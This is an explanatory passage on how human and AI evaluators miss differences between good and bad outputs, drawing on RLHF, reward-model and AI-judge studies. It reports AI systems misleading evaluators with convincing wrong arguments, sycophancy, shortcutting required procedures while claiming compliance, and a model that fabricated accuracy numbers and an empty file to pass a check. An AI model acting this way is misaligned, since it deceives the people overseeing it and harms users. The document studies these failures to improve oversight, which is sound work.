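The new review still rewards polish and still has evaluative metamers. The programs (1, 0, 1) and (0.8, 1, 0) both score 0.7, although the first is worth 0.5 and the second 0.9. But the better program now takes less effort than the other, 1.8 units compared with 2, so both pressures favour it. An evaluator therefore does not have to see every difference, as long as effort put into real quality raises the score more than the same effort put into appearances.

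Whether the optimizer polishes first depends on how much effort each improvement takes, as well as on the review. If polish took less than two-thirds as much effort as rare-case quality, it would again earn more points per unit of effort, and the optimizer would go back to polishing first. A language model that produces tidy, confident text with almost no effort could cause this shift even if the evaluator stayed the same.

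## Experiments on what human evaluators miss

The evaluators in the software and installation examples follow formulas. Real people may be easier or harder to fool, and when they approve a bad outcome, it matters why. Sometimes they have no evidence that could distinguish it from a good one, as when people watched the robot hand from a single camera and couldn't judge depth. At other times they have the evidence but don't find it or don't understand it, as when a reviewer skips the page with the error on it.

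Two cloths that match in colour under one lamp will still match under that lamp however long someone stares at them, because the evidence that would distinguish them is missing. Evaluative metamers can also arise when the evidence is present but evaluators miss it, since time and tools are among the conditions of evaluation. A reward model learns the same thing from a hurried approval as from one the evaluator couldn't have avoided with the evidence available. But the remedies differ, because extra time or care helps only if the evidence is there. One way to check is to give the same material to careful people with no time limit and see whether they can tell the outcomes apart.

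### Training language models on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

For reading, Wen and colleagues ran the training twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and once with one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI systems. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the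 benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

Thirty-five native English speakers judged the answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which version of the model produced each output, and they earned more for correct judgments.

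| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise of about 24 points for reading and 18 for programming does not come from a change in the number of wrong outputs. In the first setting, evaluators were right less than half the time after training. Haste alone would not explain that, because guessing without reading would make them right half the time.

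Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the model's outputs after it was trained as before. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, while programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most evaluators, with increases for 71% and 76% of them in the two reading settings and 90% in programming.

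Wen and colleagues also compared the model's outputs before and after training. Before training, the model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs written after training had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of following the code. One evaluator wrote four tests, saw the program pass them all and was certain it was correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

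As a control, the researchers trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their training increased false approvals much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect, but it doesn't show how closely that reward resembled the ones developers normally use.

### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the experiment's code. In the reading task, the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut each one to fewer than 500 before passing it to the language model. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, judged that 86% to 88% did not contain enough information to determine the answer. A model that guessed on those and got all the others right would be correct only about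 57% of the time, so accuracy had little room to improve.

The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The faults in the programming task were milder. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would also be harder for people to read.

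They corrected and reran one of the three settings, reading with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

In one run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but changing the model or the prompts was apparently enough to prevent the decline in accuracy. This complicates their claim that the missing text alone caused the original reward hacking.

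The original authors replied that the restrictions were part of the design, since people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article either. Chandna and colleagues object that the 2024 paper does not mention the restrictions, and that developers would normally treat them as major bugs. The objection is strong because the paper presents its training as standard practice. The human evaluators also had the passage, which the reward models standing in for them lacked.

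Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true in theory that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that it has happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they argue that the experiment provides little evidence about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

The human results are still valid for these particular outputs. People who could read the passage approved more wrong answers after the training than before. This shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, but not how often standard training has this effect. The rerun doesn't show that either, because no people judged the new answers, and a model that is right 72% of the time might still give more persuasive arguments when it is wrong.

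The programming result is probably the more reliable one. Cutting off a problem description makes a wrong program more likely, but it doesn't obviously help that program pass an evaluator's tests. The training rewarded success on simple tests, and people then used simple tests to judge the programs. The result shows what can happen when the errors a reward doesn't penalize are nearly the same ones evaluators miss.

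The difference between the original reading experiment and the rerun also fits the earlier argument about effort. A model that can read the whole story can earn approval by finding the right answer. When most of the story is missing, it can earn approval only by being persuasive. A task that is too hard for the model could have the same effect, even if the code works correctly.

### Evidence that was there to find

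Most of the evaluators' mistakes in both tasks came from missed evidence. For the reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit had worked out the correct answers from the same passages. The evaluators had three minutes, but a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed.

In the programming task, evaluators could run any test they thought of, and the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem, exposed the errors. A wrong program and a correct one might both pass four tests but differ on a fifth. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so their results don't show how much more time or skill would have helped.

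Experts miss evidence too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of false positives, where the system reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of false negatives, where it overlooked something that was.

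The experts noticed more than these figures show. In the 44% figure, an error counts as caught only if the expert gave the assessment an agreement score of 2 or lower. But an assessment with a planted error received a lower score than a correct one 77% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores had contained no information. Reducing a graded judgment to yes or no discards some of what the evaluator knows, as the pass mark did in the software review.

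How an AI system explains its answer also affects what people miss. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people judged correct were actually wrong, the same quantity as the bad share of approvals in the earlier tables. Explanations that argued only for the AI's answer produced a much higher share than other conditions. The share was lowest when the explanation gave both the merits and the weaknesses of the answer. A one-sided argument can therefore increase false approvals even when the answer stays the same.

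### Shortcuts that the text may not reveal

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studies a difference that might not appear in the evidence an evaluator sees. A user asks an AI system to open 50 files one at a time. The system agrees, processes them all with a single command and reports back. Its written reply could be the same whether or not it followed the instruction, but a log of its actions would show the difference.

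Whether the shortcut matters depends on why the user asked for the procedure. The law may require an auditor to follow it, but someone who only wants a reliable summary may lose nothing if the summary is right. The two runs are evaluative metamers only in cases like the auditor's.

Shin tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In the default condition, none of them read the files individually in any of the 60 sessions. When the request explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually on average.

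To test whether people could recognize the shortcuts, Shin asked ten non-expert volunteers to sort 29 items into genuine, partial and false compliance. They saw the system's text but not the log. Shin's main analysis excludes one rater who had information about the tools. Agreement among the other nine was κ = 0.130, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With all ten raters, it was 0.074. The system had complied in 15 of the items, and the majority of the nine recognized none of them.

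The κ statistic measures whether raters agree, not whether they are right. If nine people guessed at random among three labels, at least five would choose the right one on only about 14% of items. A majority would recognize about two of the 15 compliant items on average, and none about one time in ten. The result is therefore compatible with guessing, but there were too few items to show that the text contained no clues.

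In a preliminary test, AI judges averaged 40% to 53% correct on the same items, with a best score of 60%. Labelling every item as genuine compliance would have scored 52% (15 of 29), so most of these scores are not clear evidence that the judges found anything useful in the text. Shin instead compares them with 33% for random guessing. Scoring based on the log was at least 95% accurate on the simpler task of separating compliance from non-compliance.

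Shin also offers a theorem to show that nobody can detect these shortcuts from text alone. It uses the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that analysing a message cannot add information the message lacks. However, the theorem covers only the part of the system's behaviour that the text does not predict, which the proof assumes is statistically independent of the text. It doesn't establish how much of the behaviour the text does predict. For example, if individual reading led to more detailed reports, the amount of detail would be a clue.

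This is still the most plausible case of missing evidence in these studies, because the same words could accompany either behaviour even if the raters had done better. Raters can't distinguish the behaviours by rereading identical replies, but checking the log can help.

### A product update that users liked

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

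The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Since several changes came at once, it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the update because of the users' positive response. It later called that decision wrong.

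Users lacked some of the relevant evidence when they gave their ratings. Someone who has just been encouraged to make an impulsive decision doesn't yet know how it will turn out. But flattery is visible in the reply, and the testers did notice a difference between the old and new versions. As in the software review, the problem was how much weight each piece of evidence received.

Some users may also have wanted a more flattering assistant, even on reflection, and by their own standard the update would not have been worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the withdrawal, points out that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default cannot capture every preference. The ratings alone could not show whether users had misjudged a reply or simply liked it.

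### Defending a choice one did not make

These studies assume that evaluators at least know which verdict they gave. Wu (2026) tested that assumption in *Aligning to Illusions* using choice blindness, a method from psychology in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice for the option they rejected.

Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For some pairs, the next page showed the chosen response and asked for reasons. On four of the 20 trials, that page instead showed the rejected response and told the participant that they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none of their four.

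One participant had chosen a response that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Not every unnoticed swap led to such a reversal. Wu had AI raters compare the participants' reasons with both responses. In 21% of the swaps, the reasons matched the response on the screen. In 34.5%, they matched the one the participant had originally chosen, which suggests some memory of it. In another 35.5%, they were too vague to match to either.

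The experiment suggests that people construct at least some of their reasons on the spot instead of reporting why they made a choice. Their verdicts may be partly constructed too. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swaps of this kind influenced people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions. If verdicts are partly constructed, changing how developers ask for a comparison might change the answer, even if the evidence stays the same.

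Participants could have missed the change to their recorded choice even if the two responses looked different to them, because they had to notice the swap from memory. They saw the responses side by side when they chose, but the next page showed only one, with no label. Many of the pairs may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. People may be less likely to remember which option they chose, or to object to a swap, when they found the two about equally good.

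Ordinary annotation also differs from the experiment. Developers usually record a choice without asking for reasons, and professional tools often keep both responses on the screen. Nobody deliberately swaps the answers, so the 91% figure does not estimate how many ordinary labels are wrong.

Wu gave 15 AI judges a similar test. After a judge had made and explained its choice, the next message referred to the other response as the one it had preferred. Nine judges accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Unlike the human participants, all the judges still had their original answer in the conversation. When that answer contained only the choice, four of the 15 accepted the claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

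Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the message reported the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the judge should reconsider, the median judge switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 judges because a coding error affected the other two. A judge that gives in to pressure may still detect a difference between the responses, so this isn't evidence of a match either.

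In the last part of the study, Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models by training models of two sizes on human comparisons with up to half of the labels swapped at random. Swapping 16% of the labels for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. But swapping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy at predicting human choices by only 0.9 points, which a developer could easily overlook.

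Accuracy holds up because randomly swapping fewer than half the labels weakens a preference without reversing it. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. Swapping a random 20% of the labels reduces the share that favours A to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If half the labels are swapped, the share falls to 50% and the data no longer distinguish A from B.

Non-random errors can do more damage than random ones. The reward models lost almost all of the signal when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, but kept most of it when the swapped pairs were the 30% with the largest gaps. This matters because the AI judges were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their original preference was weak.

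Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices using a reward model trained on the unswapped labels. With half the labels swapped, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, even though the scores from the model that picked them kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Even meaningless scores would rise this way, since the highest of 64 will usually exceed the highest of eight. But the scores were not entirely random, because the model still tended to score longer responses higher, even though half-swapped labels contain no information about what people prefer.

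## How blind spots differ between humans, reward models and AI judges

A camera, like the eye, reduces a spectrum to three numbers, but its sensors weight the wavelengths differently. Two fabrics that look the same to the eye can therefore look different in a photograph, and the reverse can also happen. Colour scientists call this observer-induced metamer mismatching.

Mackiewicz and colleagues use the same formula for colour mismatches caused by a change of sensor and those caused by a change of light, since the two changes are equivalent. Modern cameras still don't quite match the eye and need software to correct their colours. But the software can't distinguish two fabrics that gave the camera identical readings, because it has only those readings.

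Two different observers can miss less together than either does alone. If a spectrum consists of 31 numbers, the eye, which takes three readings, misses changes in 28 independent directions. An eye and a camera together take six readings, and if none of these can be calculated from the others, they miss changes in only 25. With a second, identical eye in place of the camera, the number would still be 28.

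### Building a network's metamers on purpose

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, constructed metamers for artificial neural networks and tested whether people could recognize them. It is the closest experiment to building an evaluator's metamers on purpose. The networks process an image or sound in stages, and each stage turns the numbers from the previous one, called activations, into new ones. The method has four steps:

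1. Feed a natural image or recording to the network and record the activations at one stage.
2. Feed random noise to the same network.
3. Adjust the noise slightly so that its activations move closer to the recorded ones, and repeat until they match. The network itself stays fixed.
4. Show or play the result to people and ask them what it is.

The researchers accepted a match only if it was much closer than the match between random natural examples and the network classified the result the same way as the original. Each stage works only from the one before, so inputs that match at one stage also match at every later stage. Later stages therefore have at least as many metamers as earlier ones.

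The study covered ten networks that recognize objects and two that recognize spoken words. People chose among 16 categories for the images and 793 words for the sounds. Metamers from early stages often resembled the original, but many from late stages looked or sounded like noise. People recognized fewer metamers from later stages and were close to chance on images from the last ones, which the networks still classified as well as natural images.

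This was hard to predict from the networks' good performance on ordinary inputs. When the experiments began, some of the object-recognition networks were at or near the top of a benchmark for predicting brain responses.

Changes to training helped only partly. Networks that learned without category labels had somewhat more recognizable metamers at some middle stages, but not at the end. Training on images that forced a network to rely on shape instead of texture made no difference. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images correctly despite small alterations designed to fool it, helped most. Training with random alterations of the same size didn't have this benefit. People still recognized late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural images.

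The search method also affected how well people recognized the images. When Feather and colleagues required the adjusted images to be smooth, recognition improved, but people still recognized them less well than they did the metamers of adversarially trained networks.

These metamers differ in ways that people notice and a network ignores. A network can also change its answer when an image changes too little for people to notice. Neither result shows how often an optimizer would run into such cases. The noise images, like the theoretical mismatch bodies in colour science, show what is possible. To make them, Feather and colleagues could adjust every pixel and read the network's internal activations, whereas a language model in training usually produces fluent text and receives only a score.

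### Reward models and irrelevant features

Reward models can also give different scores to answers whose differences don't matter. In training data, longer or neatly formatted answers may be better on average, so a reward model can learn to score length or formatting highly even when it doesn't improve the answer.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to correct this with two kinds of artificial training pairs. For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the second kind, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the reward model learns to ignore their remaining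 differences.

The first kind of pair removes some of the reward model's metamers, and the second deliberately adds harmless ones. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance.

The researchers tested the method on RewardBench, a benchmark in which reward models choose the better of two answers. A reward model built on Gemma-2-9B averaged 87.8% accuracy with the new method, compared with 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with an earlier method called RRM. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning questions. In several of the other versions tested, the new method did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions.

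Srivastava and colleagues also altered the benchmark without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The new method did better on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration. Its accuracy still fell by about 20% from the original benchmark, compared with about 22% for RRM, so it kept much of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes.

Another approach changes the reward model itself. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the model's internal description of an answer into two parts and let only one affect the reward. The other part is meant to hold features such as length, and training discourages it from holding anything that helps predict human preferences.

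On mathematics problems from outside the training data, this model chose the better solution 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. Its average reward hardly varied with the length of the solution. The other reward models tended to give longer solutions lower rewards, so length bias doesn't always favour long answers.

Yang and colleagues then added an irrelevant stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers in a training set and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Training on the altered data instead of the original lowered the standard model's accuracy on familiar types of question by 11.4 percentage points and the new model's by 1.7.

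The method does not guarantee a result that good. The phrase helped predict which answer people preferred in the training data, and nothing in those labels marked it as irrelevant. If people consistently prefer answers for a bad reason, a model trained only on their choices cannot reliably distinguish that reason from a good one.

In the software review, such methods might reduce the weight given to polish. They could increase the weight given to rare cases only if the training labels, or the language model that writes the extra pairs, contained information about how programs handle those cases.

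### AI judges and tampered research designs

Language-model judges can explain their verdicts, which makes it easier to see where they go wrong. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and used AI to make a second version of each with one flaw in its method. A flawed version might tune one system more carefully than its competitor. The typical design was about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text. AI judges had to choose the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs.

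Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only for choosing the original both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and most of the other models scored lower. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When a model was right in just one order, the original had usually been shown first.

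As in the software review, many of the mistakes came from giving the evidence the wrong weight rather than overlooking the flaw. For some pairs, a model chose correctly when the designs were shown in one order but chose the flawed design when the order was reversed. Another AI model checked the reasoning behind these correct choices and found that it identified the planted flaw, and why it mattered, in 85.5% of cases. Judges sometimes excused a flaw as common practice or treated a more detailed description as a more rigorous one.

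Every model tested did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when it scored each design separately from 0 to 100 than when it saw the two designs together. In a sample of 1,000 pairs scored separately, Opus 5 gave the original a higher average score in 68.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that filters research proposals one at a time also has no matching version to draw its attention to the flaw.

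The benchmark depends on whether the planted flaws are real. Ebadian and colleagues had 92 people with graduate training in machine learning check 210 pairs, one person per pair, and they accepted 166 of the flaws as real and consequential. After adjusting for the extra pairs in the sample that strong models had failed, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). Some apparent errors by AI judges are therefore reasonable disagreements.

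Before learning which design contained the flaw, the validators chose between the two designs, with the differences between the texts highlighted. They chose the original in 59% of pairs and the tampered design in 35%, and were undecided about the rest. In 46 of the 73 cases where they chose the tampered design, they later accepted the flaw as real and consequential, so they had preferred the worse design by the standard they applied once they knew more. Being told about the flaw may also have made them readier to accept it.

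Three strong models evidently noticed some flaws that people missed. In 41 of the pairs that people checked, all three models had chosen the original in both orders, but the validators chose it in only 27 of those. There is less evidence that people noticed flaws the models missed. Where all three models had failed, the validators chose the original in 40 of 79 pairs, about what guessing would produce. The researchers warn against treating these choices as a measure of human performance, because the sample was unusually hard and the task was meant to check labels.

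All three models failed on the same 290 of the 1,858 pairs. If their failures were independent, there would be at most about 53 shared failures, given their individual success rates. Invalid labels account for part of the difference, but validators accepted about two-thirds of the flaws they checked in this group. At that rate, about 190 shared failures would remain.

### A check that a person would not have passed

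Automatic checks can miss things that would be obvious to a person. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models practical tasks that they could complete honestly or by exploiting the evaluation. The models could run commands, write programs and edit files. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the evaluation in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

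DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks. Thaman treats this as strong evidence of a link with reinforcement learning, but not as a clean test of its effect, because other parts of the later training also differed.

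In one task, R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program and found that the program required certain numbers in the report and a model file, but never loaded the file. R1-Zero invented plausible numbers, saved an empty file and passed the check. Its submission was an evaluative metamer of an honest one because the program couldn't distinguish them, though anyone who opened the file could. Recalculating the accuracy on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

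R1-Zero's two main types of exploit were skipping or faking steps in this way and tampering with the evaluation. Tampering doesn't produce a metamer. DeepSeek-V3's few exploits mostly involved finding answers in files that were not part of the task. The two percentages therefore include exploits that are not false matches.

Both rates rose on harder versions of the tasks, to 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. The harder versions had the same shortcuts, but a typical honest solution, across all the models, took 23 steps instead of 12. This fits the argument that optimizers favour whatever earns approval with the least effort.

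### When several judges are better than one

A person and a checking program together would have caught the empty file, because they look at different things. In the software example, programs X and Y both score 0.68 under the review M = 0.6q + 0.1r + 0.3p, although X is worth 0.8 and Y 0.5. A second reviewer who tests rare cases more, and uses 0.5q + 0.3r + 0.2p, would tell them apart, giving X 0.72 and Y 0.58.

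| Known about program X | Possible true value |
|---|---|
| One review, using M | 0.32–0.98 |
| Two reviews, both using M | 0.32–0.98 |
| Average of two reviews with different weights | 0.41–0.95 |
| Both of those scores separately | 0.71–0.86 |

Training usually needs a single reward, so developers who combine reward models often average their scores. The average is much less informative than the separate scores because it reduces two measurements to one.

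Averaging does reduce errors that the judges don't share. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Afrin and Shihab (2026) use this formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* to study what happens when a system picks the answer with the highest average score. Averaging nine judges cuts the error variance to a ninth of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated, but if the errors are correlated, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many judges there are.

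*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for nine language models from seven developers. On three datasets, the models judged how sentences relate to each other or which explanation was more plausible. On a fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two answers. The table compares a majority vote of all nine with the best single judge.

| Dataset | Independent votes the panel was worth | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy |
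|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little harsh, since nobody can identify that judge without knowing the right answers. On MNLI, the nine models averaged 67.5%, so the panel did 4.5 percentage points better than a judge picked at random would on average. But when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

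Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

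If a correlation of 0.39 also applied to scores, averaging nine judges would reduce the typical error by about a third, compared with two-thirds if their errors were uncorrelated. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for well-behaved errors, their limit on how far a search can exploit the judges shrinks in the same proportion.

These results seem to conflict with those for images and sounds. Feather and colleagues found that when people couldn't recognize one network's metamers, other networks generally couldn't either, which suggests that each network has its own blind spots. But those metamers came from a search aimed at a single network, while Kohli measured mistakes on ordinary questions. A panel may stop an optimizer from exploiting one member's quirks but still give little protection against mistakes that all its members make.

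Experiments with reward models support this. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that averaging several reward models reduced overoptimization. Averaging helped more when the models differed from their initial training on text onward than when they differed only in their later training on preferences. Even then, some reward hacking remained because all the models made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if reward models share a bias, averaging more of them brings the trained system closer to what the biased average rewards.

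Judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, their scores match those that accurate judges would give an answer two points better. Afrin and Shihab therefore conclude that detecting the error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. Disagreement between judges also doesn't show that their average score is unreliable, because errors that differ between judges tend to cancel out.

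People may be more independent than AI judges. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the first three datasets in the table. But the right answer in those datasets was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A mistake that most people made would have counted as correct, so the estimate cannot show how much people's blind spots overlap.

Reward models trained on human verdicts would inherit such mistakes, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. Adding more of these models would only make the false grasp seem better confirmed. Two people watching from different angles could expose it, even if they had the same training and standards.

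## Which hidden differences a change of conditions reveals

Several changes besides a second camera angle can do for an evaluator what a new lamp does for the eye.

| New condition | What it adds | A false match it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Real users and their inputs | A program that works only on the cases in its tests |
| Time | Consequences that follow the verdict | Encouragement to make a decision that turns out badly |
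| Rare inputs | Cases that ordinary use seldom produces | A function that handles whole numbers but not decimals |
| Expert review | Knowledge of what to look for | Readable code with a security vulnerability |
| Better tools | Evidence that people can't otherwise see | A report by a system that skipped the required procedure |

Deployment and time often provide the most relevant evidence, but it may arrive after the fault has caused damage. Testers can find the fault before release if they think of a rare input that exposes it, find an expert who can recognize it or build a tool that detects it.

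### Testing the software again

In the software example, an ordinary review gives the score M = 0.6q + 0.1r + 0.3p, while the true value is V = 0.5q + 0.5r. Suppose a second team runs a stress test that consists mostly of rare cases and ignores polish. Its score is

M′ = 0.3q + 0.7r

The table adds two programs, Z and W, to X and Y. Z is the program from the earlier comparison that differs from X in every feature but is equally good, and W is new.

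| Program | Features (q, r, p) | Review M | Stress test M′ | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.95, 0.65, 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| W | 0.600, 0.886, 0.771 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.743 |

The stress test easily separates X from Y, because Y's extra polish earns nothing in it.

Z also scores lower than X on the stress test, although the two have the same true value. Z handles rare cases worse than X does and common cases better by the same amount. So a gap in scores under new conditions shows that two outcomes differ, but not whether the difference matters.

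W matches X in both tests but is worth less. It is 0.2 worse than X on common cases. A small improvement on rare cases offsets this in the stress test, and extra polish makes up the remaining difference in the ordinary review. Anyone who treated the second test as proof that no false matches remained would miss W.

The extra test still narrows the range of possible values from 0.32–0.98 for both programs to 0.71–0.86 for X and 0.44–0.56 for Y. The new ranges don't overlap, so the two scores together prove that X is better.

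### Why a new test can add nothing

X and W differ along a direction that changes neither test score. Along it, a program gains 3 units of rare-case quality and 13 of polish for every 7 units of common-case quality it loses. With three features, one score leaves two independent directions hidden, and two scores leave one. A third score, such as a separate rating for polish, would leave none, so it would distinguish X from W.

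A set of tests removes as many hidden directions as its rank, which is the number of scores that can't be calculated from the others. Each new test raises the rank by at most one, so it removes at most one hidden direction. Repeating a test leaves the rank unchanged.

Evaluators can't always easily tell when a test will repeat what they already know. The second reviewer described earlier, who tests rare cases more than the first, uses the score 0.5q + 0.3r + 0.2p. Three times that score minus twice M is exactly M′, the stress test score. The second reviewer gives X 0.72, the same as W, so M′ for X is 3 × 0.72 − 2 × 0.68 = 0.80. Anyone who has both reviews can therefore calculate the result of the stress test without running it, even though the test looks quite unlike either review.

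Adding a test nearly identical to an existing one technically raises the rank but may not help in practice. Suppose a new review uses 0.59q + 0.11r + 0.3p, which shifts one hundredth of the weight from common cases to rare ones. X would score 0.680 and Y 0.674. If a reviewer's scores typically vary by 0.03 from day to day, each program would need about 200 reviews before the gap was twice its standard error, whereas one stress test of each program shows a gap of 0.42.

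For a real project, with far more features than anyone can list, the number of tests is therefore a poor measure of how much they cover. The function that mishandled decimals would have passed a thousand more tests on whole numbers but failed a single test with a decimal.

### Lights that look the same

Lights that look alike but have different spectra are themselves metamers, so it can be hard to see how two sets of conditions differ. Worthey's *Color Rendering* gives an extreme case in which a mixture of blue light at 446 nanometres and yellow light at 574 can match an ordinary white light. Under the mixture, people still see blues, yellows and whites, but red and green objects turn black or brown. Worthey suggests that a visitor to a room lit this way would sense something was wrong but struggle to explain it, and might just call the room dark.

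A sheet of white paper would not reveal the difference between these lamps, because it reflects every wavelength about equally and shows only the overall colour of the light. A flawless program is similarly unhelpful for comparing software tests, because it scores 1 in both the ordinary review and the stress test. A program with 0.5 on every feature also scores the same in both, 0.5. Someone who used only such even programs would conclude that the two tests were equivalent. A program with a known, lopsided fault, like Y, would show the difference.

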